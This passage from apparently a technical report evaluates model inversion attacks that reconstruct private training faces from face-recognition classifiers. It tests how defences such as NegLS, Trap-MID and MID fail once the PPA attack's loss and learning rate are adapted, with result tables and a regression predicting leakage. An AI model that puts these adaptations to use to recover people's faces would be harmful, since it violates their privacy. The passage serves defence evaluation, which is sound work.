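Later formal bounds apply directly to reconstruction, but only for unbiased estimates. PPA, which uses a generator, still recovered faces from the classifier that Torp and colleagues trained on less than 3% of the pixels.

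### Changing the loss and the step size

Researchers usually test a defence with PPA's published loss and learning rate. This is a weak test when the defence works by disturbing the gradients that PPA follows. Defences against adversarial examples had the same problem, and several failed once attackers adapted to them.

Smith and colleagues therefore adapted PPA by replacing the Poincaré loss with either cross-entropy or negatively smoothed cross-entropy, and by raising the learning rate tenfold. They attacked 13 kinds of classifier, on two datasets and with two architectures, and kept the generator and the targets fixed. The results below are for ResNet-152. "Highest" is the best attack accuracy among standard PPA and the two adapted versions.

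| Classifier | FaceScrub: test | PPA | Highest | CelebA: test | PPA | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 84.5% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 80.2% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 81.4% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 75.6% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
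| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 80.5% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% | 53.7% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9% | 34.3% | 49.2% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 80.6% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 81.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| MixUp | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 89.9% | 25.6% | 66.8% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 92.8% | 67.6% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 41.5% | 56.9% |
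| Adversarial training, stronger | 89.1% | 43.0% | 63.2% | 74.8% | 26.6% | 36.4% |

On FaceScrub, NegLS went from the strongest practical defence to one of the weaker ones when the search adapted. Trap-MID leaked more under the adapted search than an undefended classifier did under standard PPA. Every defence on FaceScrub still did better than no defence against the same range of searches, but on CelebA, MID did worse than no defence.

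The higher learning rate explains only part of the increase. Against NegLS on FaceScrub, the search at that rate reached 46.7% with cross-entropy and 69.2% with the negatively smoothed loss. This fits how NegLS works, since the smoothed loss keeps a gradient however confident the classifier is. According to Smith and colleagues, NegLS's developers had tried a cross-entropy search and a higher learning rate, but not together.

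The loss in test accuracy varies a good deal between datasets. MIDRE lowered it hardly at all on FaceScrub but by 9 points on CelebA. The two skip-connection defences gave low attack accuracy on CelebA, but they also lowered test accuracy by 31 and 42 points, and a classifier that is wrong about half the time contains less information for an attack to recover.

Results for DenseNet-169 were similar on FaceScrub, where attack accuracy rose from 21% to 84% for NegLS and from 53% to 84% for Trap-MID.

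The same changes mostly did not help IF-GMI. On the FaceScrub ResNet-152 classifiers, they raised its accuracy against NegLS from 9% to 53% and helped slightly against the two skip-connection defences, but the standard version was better against the other ten. The standard version reached 94% against BiDO and 77% against MIDRE, higher than any version of PPA. An attacker can therefore sometimes get past a defence just by choosing a different published attack.

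In *MIBench*, standard PPA still succeeded against defended classifiers. Qiu and colleagues trained ResNet-152 classifiers on 100 people from FaceScrub, using recommended settings for each defence. PPA's attack accuracy was 97% with no defence and at least 95% against MID, BiDO, NegLS and TL-DMI. Only a skip-connection defence lowered it noticeably, to 86%. All these classifiers had test accuracies of 96% or more, and Qiu and colleagues argue that current defences can't reduce leakage much while the classifier stays that accurate.

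### How many of the extra successes are real?

A more forceful search could simply produce more false positives. Smith and colleagues' robust evaluator and FaceNet distances can help check for this, though neither replaces human judgement. The table compares standard PPA with the negatively smoothed version on the FaceScrub ResNet-152 classifiers.

| Classifier | Standard evaluator | Robust evaluator | FaceNet distance |
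|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82% → 97% | 46% → 76% | 0.81 → 0.71 |
| NegLS | 11% → 69% | 7% → 48% | 1.22 → 0.80 |
| Trap-MID | 40% → 87% | 23% → 66% | 0.98 → 0.78 |
| TL-DMI | 15% → 46% | 13% → 34% | 1.09 → 0.95 |

All three measures improved for all four classifiers. The increase for NegLS is 59 points with the standard evaluator and 41 with the robust one, so perhaps a third of it depends on the evaluator. The distance is more informative. Standard PPA's reconstructions from NegLS were about as far from the private photographs as those from anti-adversarial training, where the attack almost always failed. The adapted search produced reconstructions as close as standard PPA's from an undefended classifier. Most of the increase on FaceScrub therefore seems real, at least to the extent that standard PPA's successes are. Many of those may be false positives, as the tests with Gemini and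 human judges suggested.

The CelebA results are less convincing. For the undefended classifier, the standard evaluator's score rose by 24 points, but the distance fell only from 0.85 to 0.84. For the classifier with weaker adversarial training, the adapted search mostly found images that suit the standard evaluator. The standard score rose from 42% to 57%, while the robust score fell from 71% to 67% and the distance grew from 0.82 to 0.86.

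### Predicting leakage from robustness

The original regression by Torp and colleagues predicts attack accuracy from test accuracy and robust accuracy, but it failed for defences that disturb gradients. Smith and colleagues asked whether it had failed because the attacks on classifiers with those defences were too weak. They refitted it on 16 classifiers that had either no defence or one of MID, BiDO and TL-DMI, then used it to predict leakage from 32 others, which covered the remaining practical defences, MixUp and adversarial training.

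Their measure of fit, *pseudo-R²*, is 1 for a perfect relationship. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and measured attack accuracy.

| How they measured leakage | Pseudo-R² on the 32 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPA, standard evaluator | 0.60 | 28 points |
| Highest of three searches, standard evaluator | 0.66 | 21 points |
| Standard PPA, robust evaluator | 0.70 | 16 points |
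| Highest of three searches, robust evaluator | 0.74 | 16 points |

The last version of the formula is

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = -1.92 + 3.14 A_{\text{test}} + 4.66 A_{0.0025} + 0.43 A_{0.0005} - 1.23 A_{0.00001}$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted attack accuracy. The NegLS classifier for FaceScrub has a test accuracy of 0.911 and robust accuracies of 0.068, 0.784 and 0.906. The right side comes to 0.49, which gives a prediction of 62%, compared with a measured 48%. The undefended classifier has similar robustness, and its prediction is also 62%. In other words, NegLS had barely changed the property that seems to matter. For Trap-MID, the formula predicts 49% and the measured figure is 66%.

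The improvement may also be an artifact of the robust evaluator. Eight of the 32 classifiers had adversarial training, and so did this evaluator. If they share some errors, the evaluator will score those eight too high, and the formula also predicts high scores for them. Adapting the search while keeping the standard evaluator avoids this problem, and it raised the fit only from 0.60 to 0.66.

Gradient alignment was a much worse predictor, with a pseudo-R² of 0.09 on the same 32 classifiers. Trap-MID's alignment score on FaceScrub was only 0.01, yet the adapted search succeeded 87% of the time. NegLS scored 0.22, higher than the undefended classifier's 0.14, although standard PPA almost always failed against NegLS. Unlike robust accuracy, the alignment score depends on the path a particular search takes.

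The alignment scores support the suspected link between the geometric and feature-based explanations. Anti-adversarial training lowered the score to 0.02, and the weaker adversarial training raised it to 0.42. Gradients from robust classifiers also visibly trace the eyes, nose and mouth.

None of the 13 options is satisfactory for an owner who wants both privacy and robustness. Adversarial training protects against small malicious changes to an image, but reconstructions from the adversarially trained classifier scored above 90% with the robust evaluator on FaceScrub. Anti-adversarial training resisted every search and barely reduced test accuracy, but invisible changes to an image can fool the resulting classifier. An attacker with its weights would probably fail to reconstruct someone's face, but could easily make the system mistake one person for another.
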